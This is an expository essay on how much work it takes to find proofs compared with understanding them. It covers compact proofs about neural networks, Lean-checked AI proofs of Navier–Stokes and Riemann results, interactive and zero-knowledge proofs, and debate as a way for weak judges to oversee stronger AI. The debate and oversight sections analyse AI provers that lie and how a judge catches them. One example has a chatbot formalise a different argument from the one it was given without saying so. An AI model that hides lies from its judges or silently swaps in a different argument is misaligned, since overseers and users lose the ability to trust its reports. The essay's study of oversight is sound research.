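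Under this measure, finding proofs could get harder faster than understanding them. An expert may have to try up to 2^k possibilities without the hints, but with them only has to read k bits and spend time t. If harder theorems need longer hints while t grows slowly, the ratio of the work of finding a proof to the work of understanding it grows exponentially with k. Whether harder theorems do need longer hints is an open question. The measure also applies only to experts, so it leaves out the years anyone else would need to become one.

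Hints could also measure understanding. A teacher could show students a proof, take it away, and a week later count how many hints each student needs to rebuild it.

### Shorter proofs about neural networks

Length is easier to measure when a computer does the checking. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small neural networks to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The networks answered correctly about 99.9% of the time. The researchers then wrote 102 kinds of proof that a network's accuracy is at least a given figure, and compared each proof's length with how much information it used about the network's inner workings.

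The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64^4 (about 17 million) possible inputs. This requires no understanding of the network, but each extra number in the input list multiplies the work by at least 64. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross told Filan that checking lists of 20 numbers this way would take roughly as much computing as training GPT-4.

Knowing that the network gets its answer by attending to one number in the list lets a proof avoid this exponential growth. The researchers proved that it is therefore enough to check simplified lists containing only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. For the list [12, 50, 7, 30], these include [12, 50, 12, 30] and [7, 50, 7, 30]. The work then grows with the cube of the number of possible values. Even shorter proofs use the fact that the network attends more to larger numbers and copies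 whichever number it attends to.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| One of the shorter proofs | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |

The last column estimates how many free parameters the proof leaves unexplained. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer, but they also guaranteed less. The shortest proofs guarantee almost nothing by default, but using more knowledge of the network recovers part of the loss. In the interview with Filan, Gross said that finding reasonably short proofs is "understanding-complete", meaning that nobody can do it without understanding the network. He counts only the time needed to check a proof, not the time researchers spend studying the network to find it.

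*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of networks trained on a problem in algebra. The paper's new explanation gave shorter proofs of better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommended using compact proofs to grade any explanation of a network's mechanisms for accuracy and simplicity. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlined how to build such proofs automatically from features that another program extracts from a network. For a small language model that writes simple stories, this gave meaningful guarantees for individual layers but none for the whole model.

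Noise is one of the main obstacles to compact proofs about networks. A network contains many small irregularities that hardly affect its answers, but a proof that can't show how they cancel has to assume that they add up in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short explanation, which people could follow, of why the irregularities don't add up like this. If so, some true and useful facts about networks have no compact proof, and anyone who wants to be certain of them has to rely on a long calculation.

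The evidence that short proofs require understanding is limited. The networks were tiny, the researchers call the correlation suggestive, and they learned nothing fundamentally new from the proofs. Length is also a poor guide to understanding for a single theorem, since multiplying out the two-squares identity takes fewer lines than introducing the Gaussian integers. The longer proof saves work when a reader also wants the results for a^2 + 2b^2, a^2 + 3b^2 and so on. The network proofs similarly cover millions of inputs, so a reason that applies to all of them saves a lot of work.

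### Is understanding one quantity?

At a workshop in 1980, Thurston explained his proof of a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces to specialists from several fields. He could explain some parts to topologists in two minutes, but analysts needed an hour's lecture before they began to understand them. For other parts the reverse was true, so the two groups would have ranked the parts differently by difficulty.

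How much work it takes to understand a proof therefore depends on the reader and on what the reader should be able to do afterwards. A person who has to accept or reject an AI's proof mainly needs to notice errors. That can require less understanding than Yuen wanted, since he might have confirmed the proof in an afternoon without learning where the idea came from. It can also require more than a grasp of the main ideas, as the gap in Wiles's proof showed.

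Understanding a proof can take longer than finding it. A lucky or very thorough search may produce a proof before anyone knows why it works, as happened with the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. In that case the two amounts of work are hard to compare, because a machine did much of the finding and people did the understanding.

Someone who could find a proof alone can always get one they understand in the time it takes to find it, because they can ignore the written proof and work out their own. Thurston often felt that he could write out the formal part of a paper in his own field more easily than he could work out what its authors had written. Readers who couldn't have found the proof don't have this option. Groups that met to study Thurston's notes on three-dimensional spaces told him they had spent three weeks working out the details of a single section.

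## Computer-checked proofs that people have yet to understand

A reader who can't follow a proof can still know that it is valid if a computer has checked it. Computer-checked proofs that nobody understood used to be rare, because someone had to write the formal proof by hand and could hardly do that without understanding the argument. John D. Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) quotes a 2005 estimate that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took a week's work. AI models now write formal proofs of new theorems in hours, so mathematicians can be certain that a famous conjecture is true before any of them knows why.

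### What Lean checks

A person or an AI model usually writes a Lean proof as a series of instructions, such as "simplify both sides" or "use induction on n". Lean's software expands these into a complete derivation, and a small program, the *kernel*, checks every step against the rules of logic. A mistake by the model or in the rest of the software does no harm as long as the kernel rejects the bad derivation. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, points out in *Lean* that users can also export a proof and check it with an independent program. The Lean Kernel Arena compares such programs by testing them on both valid and invalid proofs.

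The user still has to check that the proof adds no axioms of its own and doesn't contain "sorry", Lean's keyword for a step left unproved. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. The user must then also trust the code that produces this list, as Dvořák (2025) noted in *Trusted codebase size* when asking other users how many lines of code they were all relying on.

The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what people intended. For the Riemann hypothesis, a reader can judge this fairly easily. Lean's library mathlib states the hypothesis in a line or two: if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not 1 or one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function equals 0 at the negative even numbers, so the statement would be false if it didn't exclude them. It also excludes 1 because the function normally has no value there, but Lean requires every function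 to have a value everywhere. A mathematician can compare all this with a textbook in a few minutes. The definition of ζ needs checking too, but other people have used it to prove many familiar facts, which would probably have exposed a mistake.

*Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (Miranda, 2026) argues that once a proof is formal, only this comparison still needs a judge. *The Wandering Must Continue* (Park, 2026) agrees that people have to make the comparison, but considers it often the hardest part of the subject. The difficulty probably depends on the theorem. The Riemann hypothesis uses definitions more than a century old, whereas a theorem in a new theory might depend on dozens of definitions that the AI introduced itself.

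### Two earlier computer proofs

Mathematicians accepted important computer proofs long before 2026, but in the best-known cases people had devised the strategy and could explain it. The four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976, states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They showed that any map needing five colours must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then checked that any such map could be made smaller and still need five colours. There can therefore be no smallest map that needs five colours, which means there is no such map at all. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, recalls that Haken told a congress two years after the proof that the computer could print it in full on perhaps 30,000 pages, but questioned whether anyone wanted to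 see it.

The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. In 1998 Thomas Hales reduced the conjecture to a finite but enormous set of calculations about small clusters of balls. The referees could not check the whole proof, so Hales started a project to produce a formal one, and his team completed it in 2014. For both theorems, a mathematician can learn why the strategy works and leave only the long list of cases to the computer.

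### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves under pressure, internal friction and outside forces. The Clay Institute offers a prize for determining whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call *blow-up*. Any one of four results would win the prize. Alternatives A and B require a proof that flows always stay smooth when no outside force acts on them, while C and D require an example of a flow that breaks down, and allow a smooth outside force. A and C are set in infinite space, and B and D in a space that repeats itself in every direction.

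OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that its agents had proved C and D. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents, which ran an unreleased model and could execute code and message one another. They had the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and by then had written about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or almost 800 million per page of the 166-page paper. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to produce and check the Lean version.

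Cook estimates that a research paper takes 20 times as much work per page to formalise as a textbook, so a person would need 166 × 20 × 40 = 132,800 hours. Comparing this with the model's 17 hours may exaggerate the saving, since many copies of the model could have been running at once. A commenter on the post estimates that the computing cost one or two million dollars, about a tenth of the cost of human labour.

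Liu gives about 230,000 lines for the Lean code, and Gamburd gives 616,000. The larger figure may include both proofs in the public repository, OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*. According to its description, which gives no total, the repository also contains a second proof, about fluids without friction.

In the flow that the agents constructed, a vortex spirals inward and speeds up while its core shrinks. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, extracted the rates from the paper. If τ is the time left before blow-up, the core's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its length like τ^(1/2 − h), where h is a positive number below 1/100. The speed grows at most like τ^(−1/2 − h). These rates are enough to see how the speed can become infinite without infinite energy. The energy of the core is roughly its volume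 times the square of its speed:

τ^(3/2 − h) × τ^(−1 − 2h) = τ^(1/2 − 3h)

The exponent on the right is positive, so the core's energy shrinks to zero as the speed grows. OpenAI compares the core's shape to spaghetti because it gets longer relative to its width. The ratio of length to width grows like τ^(−h), so slowly that it increases less than tenfold while the time left shrinks by a factor of 10^100.

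The hard part is keeping the force smooth. If any force were allowed, every flow that preserves volume would satisfy the equations, because we could substitute the flow into them and define the force as whatever was left over. The agents did define their force this way, but it must also stay smooth at the moment the speed becomes infinite, so the enormous terms in the equations must cancel almost exactly.

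This also shows how a formal statement could go wrong. If it required the force to be smooth only *before* the blow-up, anyone could get an easy proof by picking a flow that speeds up without limit and calculating the force needed to satisfy the equations. Lean would accept this proof, although it would have no bearing on the prize problem. The project *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* guards against such mistakes by keeping small tests next to its formal statements. Some of these tests show why a particular wording is unsuitable. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* is another formal version of alternatives A to D. A sceptic can compare OpenAI's statement with both, which takes far less time than reading the proof.

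"The Navier–Stokes problem" usually means the version without a force, and Liu writes that mathematicians expected the forced version to be much easier. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a proof that blow-up can occur without a force, along with about 600,000 lines of Lean. Buckmaster and Alpöge had not released the numerical part when Liu wrote that month, so outsiders couldn't yet repeat the whole check.

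### Reading the 166 pages

The Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in OpenAI's result, according to Quanta Magazine. Gamburd reports that by 17 September somebody had rebuilt the formal proof and audited its axioms. But as of 20 September, he knew of nobody who had publicly claimed to have read the whole paper. Two days later James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that the paper "is not written for humans".

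Constantin and his co-authors nevertheless learned something from it. Besides the growth rates, they picked out one more property of the flow: inside the shrinking core, it looks exactly the same after any rotation about the central axis. They then considered what would happen if the force were *analytic*, which means that near every point a power series gives its values. An analytic function is so rigid that its values in one small region determine it everywhere. Their argument has three steps:

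1. If the force is analytic, so is the flow at every moment before the blow-up.
2. Rotate the whole flow about the axis. The rotated flow agrees with the original in the core, and both are analytic, so they agree everywhere. The entire flow is therefore symmetric.
3. A fully symmetric flow with these growth rates can't blow up. Proving this takes up most of the paper.

This argument does not apply to OpenAI's force, which is smooth but not analytic. The force is exactly 0 outside a bounded region, and an analytic function can have that property only if it is 0 everywhere. The argument does apply to a force that is 0 everywhere, because such a force is analytic, so nobody can remove the force from OpenAI's construction while keeping these two properties. The flow in Buckmaster and Alpöge's November proof must therefore lack at least one of them.

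Constantin and colleagues say they don't claim to have verified the construction. They list the statements they rely on from OpenAI's paper and reason from those. Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote in late September, in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), that the first two papers about the construction both took it as given. These readers could learn what makes the flow work, and what it can't do, without following all the estimates.

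The agents found this proof in less than four days, while experts were still struggling with the paper two weeks after the announcement. But finding the proof probably took much more total work than understanding it will. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, that would make 880,000 hours, or 440 years for someone who works 2,000 hours a year. Agent-hours are a crude unit, and some agents joined late, but even a specialist who needed a whole year to master the paper would spend only about 1/440 as many hours on it. The agents finished quickly because they could divide up the search, and reading is harder to divide.

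The proof would be easier to understand if somebody who already understood it could explain it. In August, Buckmaster and Alpöge had used AI to prove a related theorem about blow-up in frictionless fluids. They called their first draft "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics", but Buckmaster could explain the main ideas to Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call, as Gamburd recounts from Tao's blog. When OpenAI released its proof, probably nobody could have explained its main ideas that way.

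Specialists may already know some of the ideas in the proof, though. Scientific American credits the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years constructing singular flows by hand. In one construction, they add a small-scale layer to a flow and repeat this infinitely many times. Mathematicians disagree about how closely OpenAI's agents followed the pair's work. If the agents followed it closely, the people who know that work best should find the proof much easier to learn.

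### When Lean checks a different proof

Someone who works through the 166 pages has another difficulty, because Lean did not check exactly the argument on the page. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show how this can happen with a school-level example. The polynomial

p(x) = x^3 − x^2 − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof of this, which claims that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)^2. That can't be right, since at x = 0 the product is −1 and p(0) is 1. They asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean. It used the correct factors, (x − 1)^2 and (x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. The theorem is true and the formal proof is valid, but the proof that the user wrote is still wrong.

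The researchers found subtler differences between OpenAI's paper and its Lean version. Lemma 8.6 concerns functions on a torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined. N takes the derivative of a function in one fixed direction, and the lemma reverses this. Given a function F with average 0, it gives the function φ with average 0 for which Nφ = F, and limits how large the derivatives of φ can be. In the paper, a limit on the first m derivatives of φ requires a limit on the first m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean version requires a limit on the first m + 5.

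Both versions write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k, with shorter waves for larger |k|. In the paper's version, the four extra derivatives ensure that the sizes of the waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|^4. Reversing N can multiply these sizes by about |k|, which leaves terms of size 1/|k|^3. The number of waves with |k| near r grows in proportion to r, so together they contribute about r × 1/r^3 = 1/r^2, and the sum of these contributions is finite. The Lean proof instead reduces the problem to a sum of terms like 1/|k|^4, which converges faster but needs one more derivative.

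So the paper's stronger claim is correct here, although Lean didn't check it. The weaker version was enough for the theorem, because the functions involved have derivatives of every order. Bastounis and his co-authors give a second example, an estimate involving the pressure, where the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method.

None of this casts doubt on the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes it, and they don't claim to have found an error in the written proof. Liu describes the dispute as one over whether the formal *statement* matches the informal one. But these two examples concern intermediate steps, and a reader can check the final statement separately.

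The differences matter more to people who want to understand or reuse the proof. A reader who gets stuck on a lemma can't assume that Lean has confirmed it and that the mistake must be theirs. A mathematician who borrows the lemma for another paper has to check it as carefully as any other.

The researchers also argue that no program could faithfully translate every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is harder than the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. This doesn't rule out comparing a particular lemma with its formal version. After the researchers told GPT-6 Astra to look at Lemma 8.6, it made this comparison in under four minutes and found the extra derivative.

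### Seventeen million lines

The Navier–Stokes proof came with a paper, but Alpöge released his and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November as Lean code with a short explanatory note. According to Liu, the code is about 17 million lines long. A person reading one line every five seconds for eight hours every day would need about eight years to finish.

OpenAI's Lean code has somewhere between 1,400 and 3,700 lines for each page of the paper, depending on whose count is right. At those rates, 17 million lines would correspond to roughly 4,600 to 12,000 pages. This range could easily overstate how much a reader has to learn, because formal proofs often have to build up background theory that a paper would cite in one sentence, and Aryal's measurements suggest that AI-written proofs contain more repetition than those in mathlib. The line count doesn't show whether the main idea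 would fit in a few dozen pages or whether the proof consists of thousands of separate estimates with no common reason behind them.

People examined the proof of an earlier result about the same hypothesis before its Lean version was ready. Until August 2026, mathematicians had proved only that about 42% of the zeros in question have real part 1/2. An unreleased version of Claude then raised the figure to more than 66%. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the model began with more than 600 ideas, used about sixty subagents and wrote some 31 million tokens. Mathematicians read and condensed the argument, and other reviewers looked for gaps. Someone later found an independent proof of the same bounds by another method.

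That search used about 1/4,000 as many tokens as the one for the Navier–Stokes proof, and the result was presumably easier to understand. But the people involved also chose to work through the argument before publishing. If they had published only the formal proof, the theorem would have been just as certain, but others would have had to work through the argument themselves.

### Will understanding come later?

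In several cases from 2026, people did come to understand the proofs. Mathematicians explained the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture soon after its announcement. Liu describes two more cases from August. In one, Alpöge and others used Claude to construct Hadamard matrices of twelve sizes for which none had been known, and a different group later analysed the matrices' structure. (A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places.) In the other, Philip Engel wrote a self-contained exposition of Alpöge's 108-page construction on the six-dimensional sphere. According to Gamburd, Timothy Gowers has judged the machines' proofs badly written rather than unreadable.

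Gamburd is more worried about future proofs than about OpenAI's 166 pages, which he accepts people can presumably still read. He expects AI to produce proofs before long that nobody could follow in a lifetime, because the most important reward in training is the proof checker's verdict, which doesn't depend on whether a person could read the proof. To the objection that mathematicians already rely on results they haven't checked, he replies that this trust is like a promissory note, since anyone with the right training could ask to see the argument. The note couldn't be redeemed if no one could ever follow that argument.

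Proofs like this can be short. Gamburd mentions an example that the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh has discussed. A group, an algebraic system with one operation such as addition, is normally defined by several axioms. William McCune found a single axiom that can replace them, and a machine proved this in thirty lines. According to Venkatesh, a reader can't follow any two consecutive lines.

The successful cases are weak evidence against Gamburd's fear, because they involved a polynomial map and a grid of signs, which people can analyze and experts were eager to study. It is just as hard to show that a proof will never make sense to anyone, since someone may find a shorter one next year, or after 84 years, as Newman did for the prime number theorem. Some theorems have only proofs that are too long to read, but nobody knows whether any of the famous conjectures is among them.

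How hard a machine's proof is to understand depends largely on where its concepts come from. The number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed testing whether a prover given no outside data or theory can settle a conjecture of Ramanujan's whose known proof depends on a large body of theory. He expects the prover to fail. Gamburd thinks the Navier–Stokes proof was much less independent than Sarnak's test would require, because the agents could draw on everything mathematicians had published. When an AI combines existing ideas, some people already know most of what they need to follow the proof. A machine that passed Sarnak's test might do so by creating a new theory, which every reader would have to learn from the beginning.

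Proofs can also go unread because there are too many of them. Gusev and Bernal Neira had groups of AI agents work on problems in optimisation and physical science, and within weeks had more results than they could review in months. If a proof takes specialists a year to understand and machines produce a hundred more in that year, most will go unread even if all of them are readable. This seems a more immediate danger than a proof no human could ever understand, and it doesn't depend on how strange the machines' ideas become.

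Park fears that once machines can find and check theorems, universities and funders will see no need to pay people to understand them. He proposes "comprehension residencies", paid positions in which mathematicians would study important machine proofs and explain them instead of producing new results. Gamburd wants the profession to go further and count nothing as mathematics until a person understands it and can show someone else why it is true.

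Gamburd's rule could affect who gets prizes and what journals publish, but mathematicians would have little reason to ignore a computer-checked theorem before anyone understands its proof. Number theorists have proved many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean proof makes all of these unconditional, whether or not anyone understands it. But to use its method on another problem, mathematicians will have to learn how the proof works or have the machine apply the method for them.

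## How a limited judge can check a proof too long to read

To check the Riemann proof, Lean has to process all 17 million lines. A judge who can question whoever produced a proof may need to read far less. In the mid-1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined *interactive proofs*, in which a weak judge questions a powerful prover, who may be lying, and then accepts or rejects the claim.

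In a well-known example that needs no mathematics, a colour-blind judge holds two balls that look identical, and a prover says that one is red and the other green. The judge puts the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then brings them out and asks whether they were swapped. A prover who sees two colours can always tell. If the balls are the same colour, the prover can only guess, because the coin toss is unpredictable. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

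MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) give the general definition. The judge must run in polynomial time, but the prover can have unlimited computing power. An honest prover must convince the judge of a true claim with probability at least 2/3 (*completeness*), and no prover may convince the judge of a false one with probability above 1/3 (*soundness*). The exact fractions don't matter, because repeating the conversation and taking the majority verdict makes both kinds of error as rare as we like.

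### The sum-check protocol

Much of the theory rests on one protocol, which lets a prover convince a judge of the value of a sum with exponentially many terms. Sums like this come up when we count how many settings of some variables make a logical formula true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x or y" becomes the polynomial

f(x, y) = x + y − xy

which is 0 when x and y are both 0, and 1 for the other three settings. Its four values add up to 3. With 100 variables there would be 2^100 values to add.

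The protocol works with remainders after division by a prime number, here 7. A dishonest prover claims that the four values add up to 4.

1. The judge asks for the sum over y alone, as a polynomial in x. The correct answer is f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = x + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, which would expose the lie. The prover sends 2x + 1 instead. Its values are 1 and 3, which add up to 4 as claimed.
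2. The judge picks a random number from 0 to 6, say 5, and substitutes it for x. The prover's polynomial gives 11, which leaves remainder 4. So the prover now has to defend the claim that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) is 4. It is really 6.
3. The judge asks for f(5, y) as a polynomial in y. The correct answer is 5 − 4y, which is the same as 3y + 5 when we divide by 7. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, so the prover sends y + 5, whose values add up to 11 and leave the required 4.
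4. The judge picks another random number, say 3. The prover's polynomial gives 8, which leaves 1. The judge then works out f(5, 3) directly: 5 + 3 − 15 = −7, which leaves 0. The two don't match, and the judge rejects the claim.

The numbers 5 and 3 are not truth values, but the polynomial can still be evaluated at them. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so a wrong line from the prover gives the wrong value at every point except possibly one. Here 2x + 1 and x + 1 agree only at x = 0. If the judge had picked 0, the prover's next claim would have been true, and the prover could have passed the remaining checks by answering honestly. The prover has a 1 in 7 chance of escaping this way in each of the two rounds, or about 27% overall.

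For m variables, degree at most d in each, and a prime p, a false sum gets past the judge with probability at most

md/p

This follows because a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, which is the fact Dvir used for Kakeya sets. Two different polynomials of degree d therefore agree in at most d places. In each of the m rounds, a prover with a false claim has at most a d/p chance of ending up with a true one. With 100 variables, degree 3 and the prime 2^127 − 1, the chance of this happening in any round is below 1 in 10^35. The judge reads about 400 numbers and evaluates f once.

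### IP = PSPACE

A prover can show that a formula can be true by giving one setting that makes it true, so this problem is in NP. Nobody knows a short certificate for the claim that *no* setting works, but a prover can establish it with sum-check by showing that the sum is 0 (using a prime larger than the number of settings).

Adi Shamir proved that IP, the class of problems that have interactive proofs, equals PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger. It includes questions such as who wins a board game with perfect play, if the number of moves is limited. Justifying the answer may require an enormous tree of possible games, yet a judge can become almost certain of the answer after a fairly short conversation with the prover. The judge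 must use randomness, because if the prover could predict every question, it could write down the whole conversation beforehand. That transcript would serve as a certificate, so the problem would be in NP.

The prover may need an extremely long time, though. MIT's *GKR Protocol* (2026) puts the running time of Shamir's honest prover at no less than 2^(S log T) for a computation with T steps and S units of memory. For a million steps and 100 units, that is about 2^2,000. In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum found a protocol for computations that many parallel processors could finish quickly. Its prover needs to do only polynomial work.

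### Reading three bits of a proof

For a judge with no prover to question, reading a few random lines of an ordinary written proof is nearly useless. If one line in a million is wrong, a line picked at random has a one-in-a-million chance of being the wrong one.

The *PCP theorem*, on probabilistically checkable proofs, states that writing proofs differently solves this problem. As Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, any solution that a computer can check in polynomial time has an encoding in which reading just three random bits is a meaningful test. The encoding is only polynomially longer than the original.

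It relies on the same property of polynomials. We could replace two numbers a and b with a list of the values of ax + b for x = 0 to 6, again keeping remainders after division by 7. Changing a or b then changes at least six of the seven entries. The full construction is much more complicated, but it also spreads any mistake across the text. In a version by Johan Håstad, the three-bit test catches a false claim almost half the time, so 20 tests, or 60 bits, leave about a one in a million chance of missing it.

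In principle, somebody could rewrite the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in this form, and a judge could accept it after reading 60 bits. The judge would still have to study the formal statement. The prover would also have to commit to the whole text before the judge chose which bits to read, since otherwise the prover could make up bits to suit that choice.

### Certainty without any explanation

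In the game with the two balls, the judge never finds out which one is red. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff defined a *zero-knowledge proof* as one from which the judge learns nothing except that the claim is true. Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson showed how to construct one for a problem about networks. *A quick look at zero-knowledge proofs* (Bernstein and Gregory, 2026) reproduces their protocol. In it, the prover knows a way to colour a network's points with three colours so that no two linked points match, and wants to keep the colouring secret.

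1. The prover shuffles the colours at random, so that red might become blue throughout, and locks the colour of each point in its own box.
2. The judge picks a link at random, and the prover opens the boxes at its two ends.
3. If the colours match, the judge rejects the claim. Otherwise they start again with a fresh shuffle.

If the network has m links and no valid colouring, the judge has at least a 1 in m chance of catching the prover in each round. The protocol has m^2 rounds, so a network with 100 links takes 10,000, and the chance that a false claim survives them all is below 1 in 10^43.

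In each round, an honest prover shows the judge two different colours picked at random. The judge could have produced the same thing alone, so seeing them gives away nothing about the colouring. (Computers use encryption in place of boxes.)

Three-colouring is NP-complete, so a prover can turn "this statement has a formal proof of at most N symbols" into a colouring problem and convince a judge in the same way. Alpöge could in principle have convinced everyone that the Riemann hypothesis has a Lean proof without publishing a line of it. Checking a claim can therefore be easy even when the judge never sees the proof and so cannot understand it.

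People have begun to use this in practice. According to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, Google kept a quantum-computing breakthrough secret to prevent misuse, but the secrecy backfired. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a related kind of cryptographic proof, with which a company can show that a particular AI model produced a response, but not that the response is correct.

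### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way for people to supervise AI systems that can work out more than people can. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Because one system's gain is the other's loss, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the paper treats as something to test in each setting.

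One of their examples is counting primes. Say Alice claims there are 78,499 primes up to a million, which is one too many. She must also give the number up to 500,000. Her counts for the two halves have to add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points to it. They split that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds only a single number is left. The judge tests whether it is prime.

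A judge who chose the halves at random would almost never find the lie, because Alice can hide it in one number out of a million. Sum-check makes a lie show up almost everywhere, so a random check will probably catch it. Debate relies on an opponent who knows where to look for the lie.

If Alice makes only one statement, the judge can settle problems in NP, because she can state a certificate for the judge to check. If Bob may reply, the judge can settle whether Alice has a statement that no reply refutes. Each extra round lets the judge settle questions with one more level of statement and reply. Irving and colleagues show that debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, given polynomially many rounds, perfect play and a suitable polynomial-time algorithm as the judge. The proof takes only a few lines, because PSPACE problems were already known to be equivalent to asking who wins a game of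 polynomial length.

The judge has to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes *cross-examination*, in which Alice writes out the result of every elementary operation in a computation and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, Alice's result for that operation and its two inputs. For a computation of a billion operations, the judge reads about 33 bits.

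The one experiment in the 2018 paper used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that received only six pixels of each image. It classified 59.4% of the digits correctly when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them. The debaters were search programs with full access to the judge, so this is only weak evidence about debates in words.

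### When honesty takes too much work

Perfect play may be impossible in practice. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes up to 2^200 takes roughly 2^100 steps, or about 10^30, so an honest Alice couldn't give the right answer. If Alice made up a number instead, an honest Bob couldn't tell which half was wrong without doing a similar count himself.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras require that the honest debater be able to win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version of this *doubly-efficient debate*, one debater, Alice, writes down every step of a T-step computation. The other, Bob, repeats the computation and points to a wrong step if there is one, and the judge checks only that step. Each debater's work grows like T log T, while the number of human judgements stays constant. A person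 approving a contract written by an AI might read only a few disputed sentences, however long the contract is.

This kind of debate works only if the whole record has polynomial length and people could in principle check it from beginning to end. That rules out counting the primes up to 2^200, unless someone finds a much shorter method. The debaters must also be able to predict accurately what people would say about any step.

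People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat human answers as random. In their example, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and estimates a 3/4 chance that a person would find a certain study clearly flawed. If Bob objects, the judge polls people, and Alice wins if the share who find the study clearly flawed is close enough to 3/4. The conclusion must not be too sensitive to such estimates. If changing the probability of every answer by up to 1 percentage point can change the probability of the final result by at most K points, the number of judgements grows like K^2. That number doesn't depend on T, but with K = 1 the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed point. The protocol's constants were presumably chosen to make the proof simple, and a practical version might need far fewer judgements.

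A more important limitation is that the result for theorems assumes the honest debaters already have a proof to defend, and counts only the work they do afterwards. Doubly-efficient debate therefore limits the work of defending and judging a proof, but not the work of finding it.

### Human judges

Sum-check and the PCP theorem work only when the judge's test is a known formula. A lawyer's opinion about whether a clause is fair has no such formula. We could construct a polynomial that matches the lawyer's answers at 0 and 1, but to find its value at 5 we would generally have to ask the lawyer about every clause. IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem are false for computations that can consult an arbitrary "black box" of this kind. Debate still works with such a black box, because Bob can point to the answer Alice got wrong.

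The check therefore depends entirely on Bob. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that the two systems must have equal abilities and that one of them must be truthful. They show that a single untrusted prover is enough if the result stays the same when a small fraction of the black box's answers are wrong, because the judge can then check a random sample of answers. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, reduce the work this takes by resetting the AI model to a saved state after each question, so that no answer can depend on the other questions. In their largest test, the judge consulted the black box about 76 times instead of 67 million. The black box was another digit-recognising network, and human opinions may be less consistent.

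*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar condition to help a Bob who can't tell which part of Alice's argument is false. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 papers support it. If Alice says that 66 do and the claim is false, she must have misreported at least 17 of them, so Bob has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding one by checking a paper at random from the 66. If she says that 50 do, a single misreported paper could change the result. The paper lets Bob win by showing that her argument is this fragile. That rule is reasonable for a literature review, but a mathematical proof usually fails if any step does, so sampling saves little work there.

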